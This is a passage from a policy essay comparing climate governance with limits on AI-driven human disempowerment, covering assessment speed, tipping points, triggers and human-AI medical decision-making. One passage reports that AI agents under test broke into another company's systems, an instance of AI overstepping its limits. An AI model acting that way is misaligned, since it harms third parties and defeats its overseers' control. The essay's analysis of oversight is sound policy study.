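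Cotra argues that outsiders should be able to judge the evidence, partly because publishing it would show which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies they assess. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's draft bill would let AI companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator may still want to please the company in the hope of being hired again. A regulator could remove this incentive by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on the companies.

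For a narrow limit on a company, gaming looks manageable if the regulator uses measures that are costly to fake, sets fines that rise with what the company saves by gaming, audits ordinary work and picks the auditors. The regulator also needs access to the unredacted evidence, even if the public doesn't have it. Tax authorities and food inspectors already do most of this.

All of this assumes an authority outside the companies that is independent enough to displease them. If a government exceeds the limit by automating its own police or tax collection, that authority has to be a court, an opposition party or another country. If legislators depend on AI companies for money and expertise, the companies can ask for a different limit instead of faking a measurement.

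## Can assessment keep up with the pace of change?

A regulator with accurate measurements can still act too late if they are old. Governments get much of their information about climate change from large expert reports, and since 2025 they have had similar reports on AI. How much a system changes between reports gives a rough idea of whether the reports come often enough.

### Warming between IPCC reports

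The IPCC is in the middle of its seventh assessment cycle. The timetable it proposed would make the cycle about six and a half years long, much like the previous two, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, estimate that human activity had caused 1.37°C of warming by 2025 and was adding 0.27°C per decade. Over one cycle, that comes to:

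0.027°C a year × 6.5 years ≈ 0.18°C

The rate itself is uncertain (0.2 to 0.4°C per decade), which makes the range 0.13 to 0.26°C.

The threshold for the Atlantic circulation may lie anywhere in a 6.6°C range, so 0.18°C of warming hardly matters, and a six-year-old report is still a fair guide. For coral reefs, 0.18°C is more than a third of the estimated range. It is also more than the 0.13°C that remained in 2025 before human-caused warming reached 1.5°C, which at the present rate will happen around 2030, close to the end of the assessment cycle.

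Governments can't agree on when the IPCC should publish its three main reports, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it. Many countries want all three in time for the global stocktake, a UN review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. Others, including India and Saudi Arabia, want the reports on impacts and on limiting climate change to come out afterwards. In October 2026 they failed to settle this for the sixth meeting in a row, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four remaining options, under which the last of the three reports would appear between September 2028 and July 2029. The IPCC plans to release a synthesis of all three by late 2029.

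Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off talks on the AR7 timetable until March. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that all three reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026.

The IPCC's assessment cycle is slow, so Forster and colleagues publish the main climate indicators every year. They use methods that the IPCC has already assessed, which avoids a new argument about how to calculate the indicators. Reports on AI are also frequent, but there is no agreed indicator of human influence for them to update.

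### Assessing AI

The *International AI Safety Report*, backed by 30 countries, first appeared in January 2025 and was meant to be annual. By October, its chair, Bengio, and two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, thought the field was moving far too fast for that. Their article *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explains that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had gone from a recent development to an everyday tool in nine months. They therefore added a shorter update that month. A second update to Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2025* followed in late November. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* announced the next full report, to which over 100 experts contributed, in February 2026.

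The United Nations General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, in August 2025. The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out in July 2026, and its next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in May 2027. The panel warns that policymakers who wait for clear scientific evidence before they govern AI may act too late.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also publish briefs between its annual reports. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published an assessment on 21 September, which its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises. The panel can work this quickly partly because the UN does not review or approve its findings, whereas governments approve the summaries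 of IPCC reports line by line. Governments may feel less bound by the panel's findings as a result. The annual reports also leave out military AI, although the argument for gradual disempowerment relies heavily on soldiers' ability to refuse orders.

Publishing faster doesn't speed up agreement. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that climate scientists spent years building a consensus that reassured policymakers, and that people working on AI safety may not have that long.

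### How much AI changes in a year

The best-known measure of AI's progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about 131 days for models released since 2023, and about 197 days over the whole record. In one year, the horizon therefore grows by a factor of:

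2^(365/131) ≈ 6.9

The slower doubling time gives a factor of 3.6. Over an IPCC cycle of six and a half years, a doubling time of 131 days would mean 18 doublings, or nearly 300,000 times the starting length. That extrapolation is too long to be reliable, but it shows why nobody proposes to assess AI on the IPCC's schedule.

METR's newer results, from November 2026, use much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had already acknowledged in May, in *Task-Completion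 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its previous set of tasks.

A sevenfold longer time horizon also doesn't mean that a model is seven times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

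A different measure has risen even faster. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. A report published in February with the correct figure would have been too low by a factor of more than 26 by August.

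The pace may still be rising. METR estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. If progress is twice as fast, a yearly report has to cover as much of it as two reports did before.

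### Capability is not influence

All this would matter less if institutions took decades to make use of what AI can do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that they will. They distinguish between the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Invention can be very fast, but adoption is slow because people have to learn new habits, and organisations have to rearrange their work and decide who is liable for mistakes.

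Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as their historical example. Factories gained little from it for about forty years, because owners first had to redesign the whole building around many small motors instead of one central engine. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with adoption slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

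A strong objection to using METR's doubling time here is that the threshold, if there is one, concerns how much influence people have handed over to AI, and task length is a poor measure of that. An AI system that could judge asylum claims perfectly takes no influence from anyone until a ministry lets it judge them. METR also warns that its tasks are much tidier than most jobs, and that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs.

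AI adoption appears to be rising more gradually. According to the US Census Bureau's regular survey, 3.7% of American businesses were using AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023 and 9.7% in August 2025, an increase of about 3 percentage points a year. Bengio and colleagues reported in October 2025 that more than half of professional software developers in one survey used AI tools regularly, but that the effects on the overall labour market were limited.

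Suppose software makes 10% of a government's decisions on welfare claims, and the government wants to act before that share reaches 30%. If the share grows by as many percentage points a year as business use did, it will reach 30% in 6.4 years, which leaves time for six annual reports. But the survey data on business use also fit steady doubling every 16 or 17 months. At that rate, the share would reach 30% in a little over two years, after two reports. If the welfare agency moved as fast as Anthropic's research teams did, the share would reach 30% in five months, possibly before any report came out.

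So annual assessment is probably frequent enough if adoption is what matters and most institutions behave like the average American business. There are two reasons to doubt that they always will.

Most of the delay in adopting AI comes before an organisation first uses it. A welfare agency may need three years to connect software to its files, train its staff and satisfy its lawyers. After that, the supplier can replace the model overnight, and software that used to summarise claims can start to recommend decisions. Officials still have to choose to follow the recommendations, as Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, but they can start doing so gradually, when they are busy, without a new contract or a change in the law. An assessment should therefore count the decisions that software makes, since that count could rise while the number of agencies using AI stays the same.

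Averages also hide the places where adoption is fastest. AI companies are unusual because their staff know the technology well, most of their work is already on computers, and few outside rules apply to it. But people at these companies also decide what the next models will be able to do. If influence over those decisions passed to AI within a year or two, a survey of all American businesses would not show it.

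### When speed is the danger

The calculations so far estimate how soon capability or adoption will reach a certain level. Climate scientists have also studied systems that fail because conditions change too fast, even though the same change would not be dangerous if it happened slowly. Researchers now call this rate-induced tipping, and Peter Ashwin and colleagues set out the mathematics in *Tipping points in open systems* (2012).

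Picture the ball in its valley again, but suppose that the forcing slides the whole valley to the right without changing its shape. The ball follows, with a lag. Let x be the position of the ball, λ the position of the valley and r the speed at which λ increases. A simple equation, adapted from the 2012 paper, is:

dx/dt = 1 − (x − λ)²

When the valley stands still, the ball rests at λ + 1, and the ridge is behind it at λ − 1. This holds wherever the valley is, so no value of λ is dangerous in itself. To see the effect of movement, let y = x − λ be the ball's position relative to the valley. Then:

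dy/dt = 1 − r − y²

The ball can settle only where the right-hand side is zero, at y = √(1 − r). At a speed of r = 0.75, it settles at 0.5 instead of 1, so it trails closer to the ridge. At a speed of 1 it can only just settle, at y = 0, and at any higher speed the ridge eventually overtakes it.

A short burst of speed does no lasting harm if a pause begins in time. At a speed of 1.25, a ball that starts at rest takes about 4.4 units of time to fall back to the ridge. If the valley stops after 4 units, the ball rolls back to its resting place, but after 5 it has already gone over.

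The best-known example in climate science is the "compost bomb". Microbes that break down peat give off heat, and they work faster when the soil is warmer. If the air warms slowly, the extra heat escapes and the peat gradually loses carbon, which leaves the microbes less to feed on. If the air warms faster than a critical rate, heat builds up before the microbes have used up much of the carbon, so the soil heats up rapidly and the peat may start to smoulder. The same final air temperature can be safe or disastrous depending on how quickly the air reaches it. This result comes from models, and nobody has seen it happen across a whole peatland.

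Institutions could plausibly fail in the same way. According to an essay in Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, workers and institutions are likely to struggle with the rate at which AI changes the economy. For example, a government might be able to train 50 inspectors a year, each of whom can supervise ten AI systems. If its agencies introduce 400 systems a year, all 4,000 systems will have an inspector after ten years. If they introduce 700 a year, they will have only 1,400 after two years, but 400 of those will have no inspector because the agencies added systems faster than the government could train people to supervise them.

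A backlog of inspections can be cleared. It would become a tipping point only if it made itself worse. This might happen if agencies responded to the delays by letting software do the inspecting, so that fewer people learned the job and nobody was left to train new inspectors.

For this kind of failure, the right limit is one on the pace of change, such as a maximum number of new systems per year. Article 2 of the climate convention has a similar clause about giving ecosystems time to adapt. The advantage of limiting pace is that nobody needs to know how much delegation is too much in total. But setting the limit still requires an estimate of how fast institutions can adapt, which is much harder to measure reliably than how heat moves through peat.

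A speed limit also would not prevent a slow but complete handover. If software took over 2% of a government's decisions every year, each step might be easy to absorb, but after fifty years people would decide nothing. Unlike rate-induced tipping, in which a society could lose control by moving too fast, the loss Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen at any speed. A speed limit would therefore have to go with a limit on how much is handed over in total.

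### Triggers agreed in advance

Engineers who plan flood defences use a method called adaptive pathways when they don't know how soon they will reach a limit. A leading example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London and the estuary. Nobody knows how high the sea will be in 2100. Building for the worst case now might waste billions, while waiting for certainty might leave too little time to build anything.

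The plan therefore sets out several possible sequences of measures, from raising walls and improving the Thames Barrier to building a new barrier downstream. It also lists ten indicators to monitor, including sea level, the condition of the defences and development on the flood plain. For each big measure, planners start from the point at which the city will need it and subtract the time it takes to design, approve and build. The result is the trigger point at which the government must decide.

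When the agency updated the plan in 2023, it brought the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier forward from 2065 to 2050. The government has until about 2040 to choose how to protect the estuary at the end of the century, and the chosen scheme must be working by 2070.

The trigger also has to allow for the gap between measurements, because the indicator may cross it just after somebody has looked:

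trigger = limit − rate of change × (lead time + gap between measurements)

Suppose the sea rises 8 mm a year, a new barrier takes 30 years to build, and planners review the figures every ten years. They must decide whether to build while the sea is still 32 cm below the limit (8 mm a year × 40 years). If the sea turns out to be rising faster, they must decide sooner, but they have decades to notice.

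### When the lead time is months

AI would leave governments much less time to respond than climate change does. The European Union took about 1,200 days to get from proposing its AI Act to bringing it into force, long enough for METR's time horizon to double nine times. If a government wanted such a law in force before AI could do a month-long task (160 hours), it would have to start when AI could do only 17-minute tasks, before anyone could have known what the law needed to address.

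Adoption gives better results, at least at ordinary speeds. The 30% limit on welfare decisions again serves as an example, this time to compare a new law based on yearly measurements with an action that takes 90 days and relies on monthly measurements.

| Growth in the share of decisions that software makes | Trigger with a 1,200-day lead time and yearly measurements | Trigger with a 90-day lead time and monthly measurements |
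|---|---|---|
| 3 points a year, like AI use among US businesses | 17% | 29% |
| 25 points in six months, like Claude's role at Anthropic | None early enough, even at 0% | 14% |

Ordinary legislation can keep up with the slower pace. At the faster pace, legislation would already be too late when it started, but a 90-day measure would still work. Pre-agreed triggers can therefore work even when change is very rapid, if governments do the slow work beforehand.

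Other fields routinely prepare their responses in advance. When the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes without waiting for a committee to meet. The Thames Barrier took eight years to build, but its operators can close it in a couple of hours when a dangerous tide is coming towards London. A legislature could similarly pass a law now that requires an agency to stop handing new kinds of decisions to software once the share reaches 14%.

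Some proposals for AI already have lead times this short. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next leading model by six weeks. The company has also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, so 90 days would leave time for testing and some debate about the results. But such a wait limits capability, and businesses and ministries could still spend the 90 days installing the models they already have.

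Frequent measurements also bring false alarms. If a monthly reading has a 5% chance of crossing the trigger by mistake, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). Requiring two high readings in a row cuts this to about 3% if the errors are independent, but it adds a month to the delay. At the faster pace in the table, that month adds another 4 points, so the trigger would have to drop from 14% to about 10%, the agency's current level. Officials who have experienced several false alarms will be tempted to raise the trigger. It would help if the first response caused little disruption and were easy to reverse, such as a temporary halt to new delegation, with more disruptive measures kept for a second trigger.

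If a welfare agency's trigger went off after most of its caseworkers had left, the agency might respond too slowly, like the groups in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment that got their warning halfway through. To make the trigger credible, the government would have to pay enough caseworkers to stay in practice, even while software handled many claims more cheaply.

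## Can the harm be limited without giving up the benefit?

Paying caseworkers to stay in practice means giving up some of the savings that made the software attractive. Climate policy involves trade-offs of this kind too. Burning fossil fuels released carbon dioxide, but it also heated homes, made steel and fertiliser cheap, and helped billions of people out of poverty. Both cases therefore mix harm with benefit, but they may differ in separability, the degree to which people can reduce a harm while keeping the benefit that comes with it.

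### How emissions came apart from growth

The climate harm from energy depends on two numbers:

emissions = energy use × emissions per unit of energy

An economy that uses 100 units of energy and emits half a tonne of carbon dioxide per unit emits 50 tonnes. If it doubles its energy use but cuts emissions per unit by 90%, it emits 10 tonnes. Emissions per unit can fall almost to zero because nobody wants the carbon dioxide, and a kettle boils just as well on electricity from a wind farm.

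Britain's greenhouse gas emissions have more than halved since 1990, while its economy has grown by about 80%. Moving factories abroad explains part of the fall, but emissions have dropped even counting those from making the country's imports. In its 2025 report, the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists that tallies emissions, counted 35 countries whose emissions fell over the previous decade while their economies grew, about twice as many as in the decade before. Countries can therefore cut emissions without giving up growth, but the world has not done so fast enough, and global emissions still reached a record in 2025.

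A similar equation for disempowerment would be:

influence lost = decisions handed over × influence lost per decision

Nobody can measure either factor in the equation yet, but it implies that separating the harm from the benefit would require people to hand over many decisions while losing almost no influence with each one. This is possible if they can easily overrule the software and know when they should, but much harder if the benefit comes from not having a person decide.

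### What a doctor's final say costs

Medicine is a good test because the benefit of AI is large and doctors already have the authority. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

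The physicians worked alone, whereas hospitals usually send the hardest cases to specialists. The study also didn't test whether real patients would recover. But the gap is wide enough to ask what patients would lose if a physician like those in the study kept the final say.

If the physician never overrules the software, patients get the full 83%, but the final say is a formality. If the physician replaces the software's diagnosis in a random quarter of the hard cases, accuracy falls to about 71%:

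0.75 × 83% + 0.25 × 36% ≈ 71%

About 12 more patients in every 100 would get a wrong diagnosis. A good physician would not overrule at random, of course. Let a be the software's accuracy, s the chance that the physician corrects a wrong diagnosis, and h the chance that the physician spoils a right one. The final say improves accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled diagnoses:

(1 − a) × s > a × h

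If the software is right 83% of the time, a physician with the final say must be 4.9 times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer (0.83 ÷ 0.17) to avoid lowering accuracy overall. The required ratio would be only 1.5 if the software were right 60% of the time, but 19 if it were right 95% of the time. A physician's final say that once helped patients can therefore start to harm them simply because the software has improved.

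### When people and AI work together

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In one on identifying birds, people got 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The people who were better than the AI also seem to have been better at judging when to trust it.

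*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats this difference in ability as the decisive result. When people were better than the AI, working with it improved on their own performance by 0.46 in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their typical spread. When the AI was better, people and AI together scored 0.54 below the AI alone.

The newest evidence gives less reason to think the losses are disappearing than earlier results did. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2022 and 2023 experiments in the 2024 survey showed no overall loss or gain. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the survey with 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than about 70% of those without it, if scores follow a bell curve. But people with AI scored 0.35 standard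 deviations below whichever did better alone, people or AI, compared with 0.23 in the 2024 survey.

The shortfall of 0.35 comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers don't test the AI alone. Without the outliers, the shortfall shrinks to 0.20. AI agents found and read the papers, and humans checked only a small part of their work. Still, two surveys with almost no experiments in common found the same pattern.

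*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled clinical studies and found that doctors with AI did not always beat the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. Newer tools may help doctors more. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with AI included the right diagnosis among their top three about 75% of the time, compared with 62% without it.

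*From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* is more optimistic, and cites a review in which doctors and AI together outperformed either alone. But its examples, such as finding more polyps during a colonoscopy, mostly show that AI helps doctors. How much benefit is lost by giving doctors the final say depends on whether they also help the AI. In a colonoscopy they clearly do, because someone has to steer the instrument.

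People can make a good system worse. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that they accept wrong advice because it looks authoritative and reject right advice because they don't understand it. They also become less watchful after a long run of correct answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. In another experiment, recruiters who had better AI read CVs less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters whose AI was deliberately flawed.

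This makes it hard to know whether people with the final say are actually deciding. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reports on 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians could see a list of diagnoses suggested by AI. They chose a diagnosis from the list 84% of the time, and the top one 61% of the time. These figures don't show how often clinicians deferred to the AI and how often they would have reached the same diagnosis unaided.

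### Where people can keep authority cheaply

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. They caution that other features of those experiments may explain the difference. Dividing the work is still sensible, because people give up much less of AI's benefit by keeping some parts of a task than by keeping others. They give up little by keeping authority when checking an answer is easier than finding it and there is time to check, or when the decision depends on what somebody wants.

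| Use of AI | What people could keep | What keeping it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a letter | Reading and changing it before it goes out | A few minutes |
| Comparing cancer treatments | The patient's choice between a longer life and fewer side effects | Very little, since good advice depends on the patient's wishes anyway |
| Diagnosing a rare disease | A physician's power to overrule the software | More wrong diagnoses, unless the physician is good at spotting errors |
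| Blocking fraudulent card payments | Approval of every payment | Hours of waiting at the till |
| Running a welfare office | Enough trained staff to take over | Much of the money the software saves |

Medicine appears in two rows because keeping a doctor's authority over the diagnosis would give up much more of the benefit than keeping a patient's authority over the treatment. A health service could let software diagnose and still leave every patient free to refuse surgery, so a limit that protected the patient's choice would give up almost none of the benefit.

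But this protects only explicit control, not the implicit control people have because institutions need them. A health service that cannot run without its doctors has to listen when they threaten to strike. If software lets it manage with half as many, needing fewer doctors both saves money and weakens the threat. The owner of a power station has no use for the carbon dioxide it emits, but a hospital manager who buys software in order to need fewer doctors cannot remove the effect on doctors' bargaining power, because needing fewer of them is the purpose of the purchase.

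The most serious difference between the two cases is that the harm of AI disempowerment can't be separated from the benefit. Engineers can look for a cleaner way to make electricity, but when AI replaces someone's work, the benefit and the harm both come from no longer needing that person.

### Why people get round costly limits

Kulveit and colleagues consider several ways to limit AI's influence, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on what AI systems may own. They warn that such limits often sacrifice value, and that the incentive to evade a limit grows with the value it sacrifices. Hospitals have little reason to evade a rule that patients must consent to surgery, because getting consent takes only a few minutes. But requiring physicians to diagnose the hardest cases without software could lead to 47 more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients, according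 to Microsoft's figures. Hospitals would want to evade this rule, and so would many patients, who could upload their test results to a chatbot at home.

Countries face the same temptation. If some give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the countries whose citizens have the least influence may end up with the strongest economies. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits to be mostly stopgaps, though perhaps important ones while people work on better solutions.

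Their argument explains why people would want to evade a limit, but people with a motive don't always act on it. Almost every country bans the sale of kidneys, even though patients die waiting for one and some would pay large sums. A black market exists, but most hospitals obey the ban. A transplant needs a surgical team and leaves records, and most doctors think the trade is wrong. Delegating a decision is far easier to hide, since a tired physician can simply click "agree" without reading. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend cultural norms that favour human influence, and the kidney ban suggests that norms can hold even against a large financial incentive.

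As clean energy becomes cheaper, countries give up less by limiting emissions and have less reason to evade the limit. The pressure to evade a limit on delegating to AI instead grows as AI improves, because keeping to the limit means giving up more of the benefit.

### Who gains and who loses

The people who gain most from emissions are often not the people who suffer from them. The economist Lucas Chancel estimated in 2022 that the richest tenth of the world's population causes nearly half of emissions. Much of the damage will fall on poorer countries and on people not yet born.

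With AI, the same person often both gains and loses. A patient who gets a better diagnosis from software is also a citizen of a country whose health service now depends less on people. People can care about this loss out of self-interest alone. Agreeing on a limit may still be hard, because a person can face a dilemma even when both the gain and the loss are their own.

Suppose a million people can each gain $100 by using an AI service, and each user does $200 of damage to human influence, spread evenly across all million people. Each person's own decision to sign up gains them $100 and costs them a fiftieth of a cent, so everyone signs up. But together their decisions cost each person $200, which leaves everyone $100 worse off.

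A limit could make all of them better off, but it would be hard to defend in public. A politician who wants to restrict coal can point to people whose homes will flood, while one who wants to restrict AI diagnosis has to ask patients to accept worse care now to keep influence they may not notice losing. Those patients may also welcome depending on AI. The people who gain are not always the people who lose, either. Today's adults may enjoy the services while their children inherit institutions that no longer need people.

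### A higher price in the threshold game

In Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold game, selfish players stop cooperating when the threshold's range is wider than about 15.8 chips. This dividing line is the €15 loss divided by €0.95, which is the €1 price of a costly chip minus the €0.05 it pays its buyer. If AI makes restraint more expensive, that corresponds to a higher chip price. Doubling the price to €2 lowers the dividing line to 15/1.95, or about 7.7 chips.

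| Price of a costly chip | Dividing line | Widest range in the experiment that allows cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| €0.50 | 33.3 chips | 135 to 165 |
| €1 | 15.8 chips | 145 to 155 |
| €2 | 7.7 chips | None, only an exact threshold of 150 |

With a range of 145 to 155, each extra chip is still worth €1.55 to its buyer, but that is now less than it costs. Cooperation is no longer in the players' interest, even though they know as much about the threshold as before. (They would also need more than the €11 they started with to reach 155 chips at the higher price.) The loss they fear would have to double as well, to €30, to bring the line back to about where it was.

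Better measurement may therefore not be enough if restraint means giving up more and more. Cheap alternatives help because they reduce what has to be given up. At €0.50 a chip, players could cooperate with a threshold range three times as wide as 145 to 155. If the price fell below €0.05, each chip would pay for itself and players would buy it without any threshold or treaty, much as countries now build solar farms because they are cheap.

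### Does the prize for defecting keep growing?

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost any mental task), argues that time helps with most shared problems but not with this one. Overfishing starts as a prisoners' dilemma, but nobody profits from an empty sea, so the prize for defecting shrinks as the fish run out. The dilemma then becomes a stag hunt, in which each party does best by cooperating as long as the others do. The essay makes the same prediction about climate change. In AI, the prize does not shrink with use, and the leader's advantage may compound. The race might also have only one round, and rivals cannot see each other's failures the way fishing crews can see that the fish are gone.

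The account fits fishing better than it fits the climate. A country that burns coal suffers only a small part of the damage it causes, so worse damage does not by itself remove the temptation to burn it. The benefit of burning coal has shrunk largely because solar power has become around 90% cheaper since 2010. That drop in price took deliberate effort, including by governments such as Germany's, which paid for solar panels when they were still poor value.

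Gradual disempowerment also differs from a one-round race because millions of organisations would decide repeatedly how much to delegate to AI, and they could watch and respond to one another. But every improvement in AI increases what an organisation saves by delegating more than its rivals, so the growing incentive to delegate remains a problem.

The essay's own counterargument is that a developer who races may not get the benefit it expects, because it may lose control of what it builds. The essay's payoffs only rank the outcomes, but treating them as amounts illustrates the point. If both sides cooperate, each gets 3. A side that races alone gets 4 if it keeps control and, say, 1 if it does not. Racing alone is then worth more than cooperating only if the chance of keeping control is above two-thirds. Evidence that developers were likely to lose control could therefore persuade even selfish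 ones to hold back. This argument works less well against gradual disempowerment, because a hospital that delegates more to software than its rivals do usually saves money, and people can lose influence even when the software works as intended.

The more promising reply is that better oversight tools could do for AI what cheap solar power did for energy. In the earlier example, the software gets 83 of 100 hard medical cases right. Suppose a tool passes the 20 most doubtful cases to a physician, including 12 of the software's 17 errors. The software would have got only 8 of those 20 right. A physician who is right 36% of the time would get about 7, so overall accuracy would be 82% instead of 83%. If the 20 cases had been chosen at random, it would have been 74%. A good way of choosing cases could therefore preserve the physician's authority with almost no loss of accuracy, and a physician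 who did better on the doubtful cases would improve the results.

The design of such tools matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several formats of AI advice on physicians reading scans. The format made a large difference overall, though neither ordinary advice nor a list of possible diagnoses clearly improved accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations.

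A solar panel installed in 2015 still replaces as much coal as a similar panel would today, but a tool built to check the AI of 2015 would be useless now, because oversight has to improve as fast as the systems it covers. And if the software's errors fell from 17 in 100 to 2, the tool might pass only three or four cases to the physician, who would then have real authority over very little.

Governments could still pay for oversight tools before they are profitable, as they did with solar panels. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenues and using some of the money to subsidise human participation in important sectors. But people kept in jobs their employer no longer needs depend on whoever pays the subsidy. Kulveit and colleagues see the same danger in redistribution, which could give the state economic leverage over its citizens. Subsidising tools that make human judgement useful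 is safer, because employers would then have a reason to keep people after the subsidy ended.

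## What if the people affected approve of the loss?

Approving of climate change doesn't alter its physical effects. If every resident of a low-lying island voted to welcome a metre of sea-level rise, the water would still cover the same fields. A vote to let software run the island's government is different, because a transfer of power that people freely choose may not be a loss. People regularly hand decisions to lawyers, pilots and elected representatives without feeling that something has been taken from them.

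Some people welcome warming too, such as farmers in cold countries who expect longer growing seasons, but their approval doesn't help a farmer elsewhere whose land floods. With AI, a person's approval of losing power might change whether the loss harms them. Anyone who wants a danger limit on disempowerment therefore has to explain when approval removes the harm and when it only hides it.

### Getting used to warming

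Climate policy has a version of this problem, because people's idea of normal weather shifts as the climate warms. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured this shift using 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States. The researchers compared each county's weekly temperatures with the average for the same week in 1981–1990. Temperatures had changed more in some counties than in others, so the researchers could compare how people reacted to the same unusual temperature when it was new to them and when they had experienced it several years in a row.

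Unusually cold weather in a cold season made people post more about the weather at first, but the effect disappeared after about five years of repetition. Unusual heat in humid places stopped attracting comment even faster, although that estimate is less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

If the world warms by 0.27°C per decade and people's idea of normal lags five years behind, the weather will seem only about 0.14°C too warm (0.027 × 5), whether total warming is one degree or four. When Moore and colleagues applied their moving baseline to projections for the United States under very high emissions, they found that 26% of years in this century would still seem cooler than normal.

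But people still minded the temperature after they had stopped remarking on it. Moore and colleagues also scored the mood of posts that had nothing to do with the weather, and extreme temperatures still made those posts gloomier after five to ten years of exposure. Mood on Twitter is a crude measure of harm, and floods or wildfires may be harder to get used to than a warm week. Still, *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* cites research on suicide and emergency hospital visits that also found no sign of people adapting to rising temperatures.

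The baseline can also shift between generations. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* describes a study in Alaska where the share of younger people who thought water had become worse and scarcer was over 70% lower than the share of older people who thought so. Other studies in the review found almost no difference between generations. Older people may also misremember how good things used to be.

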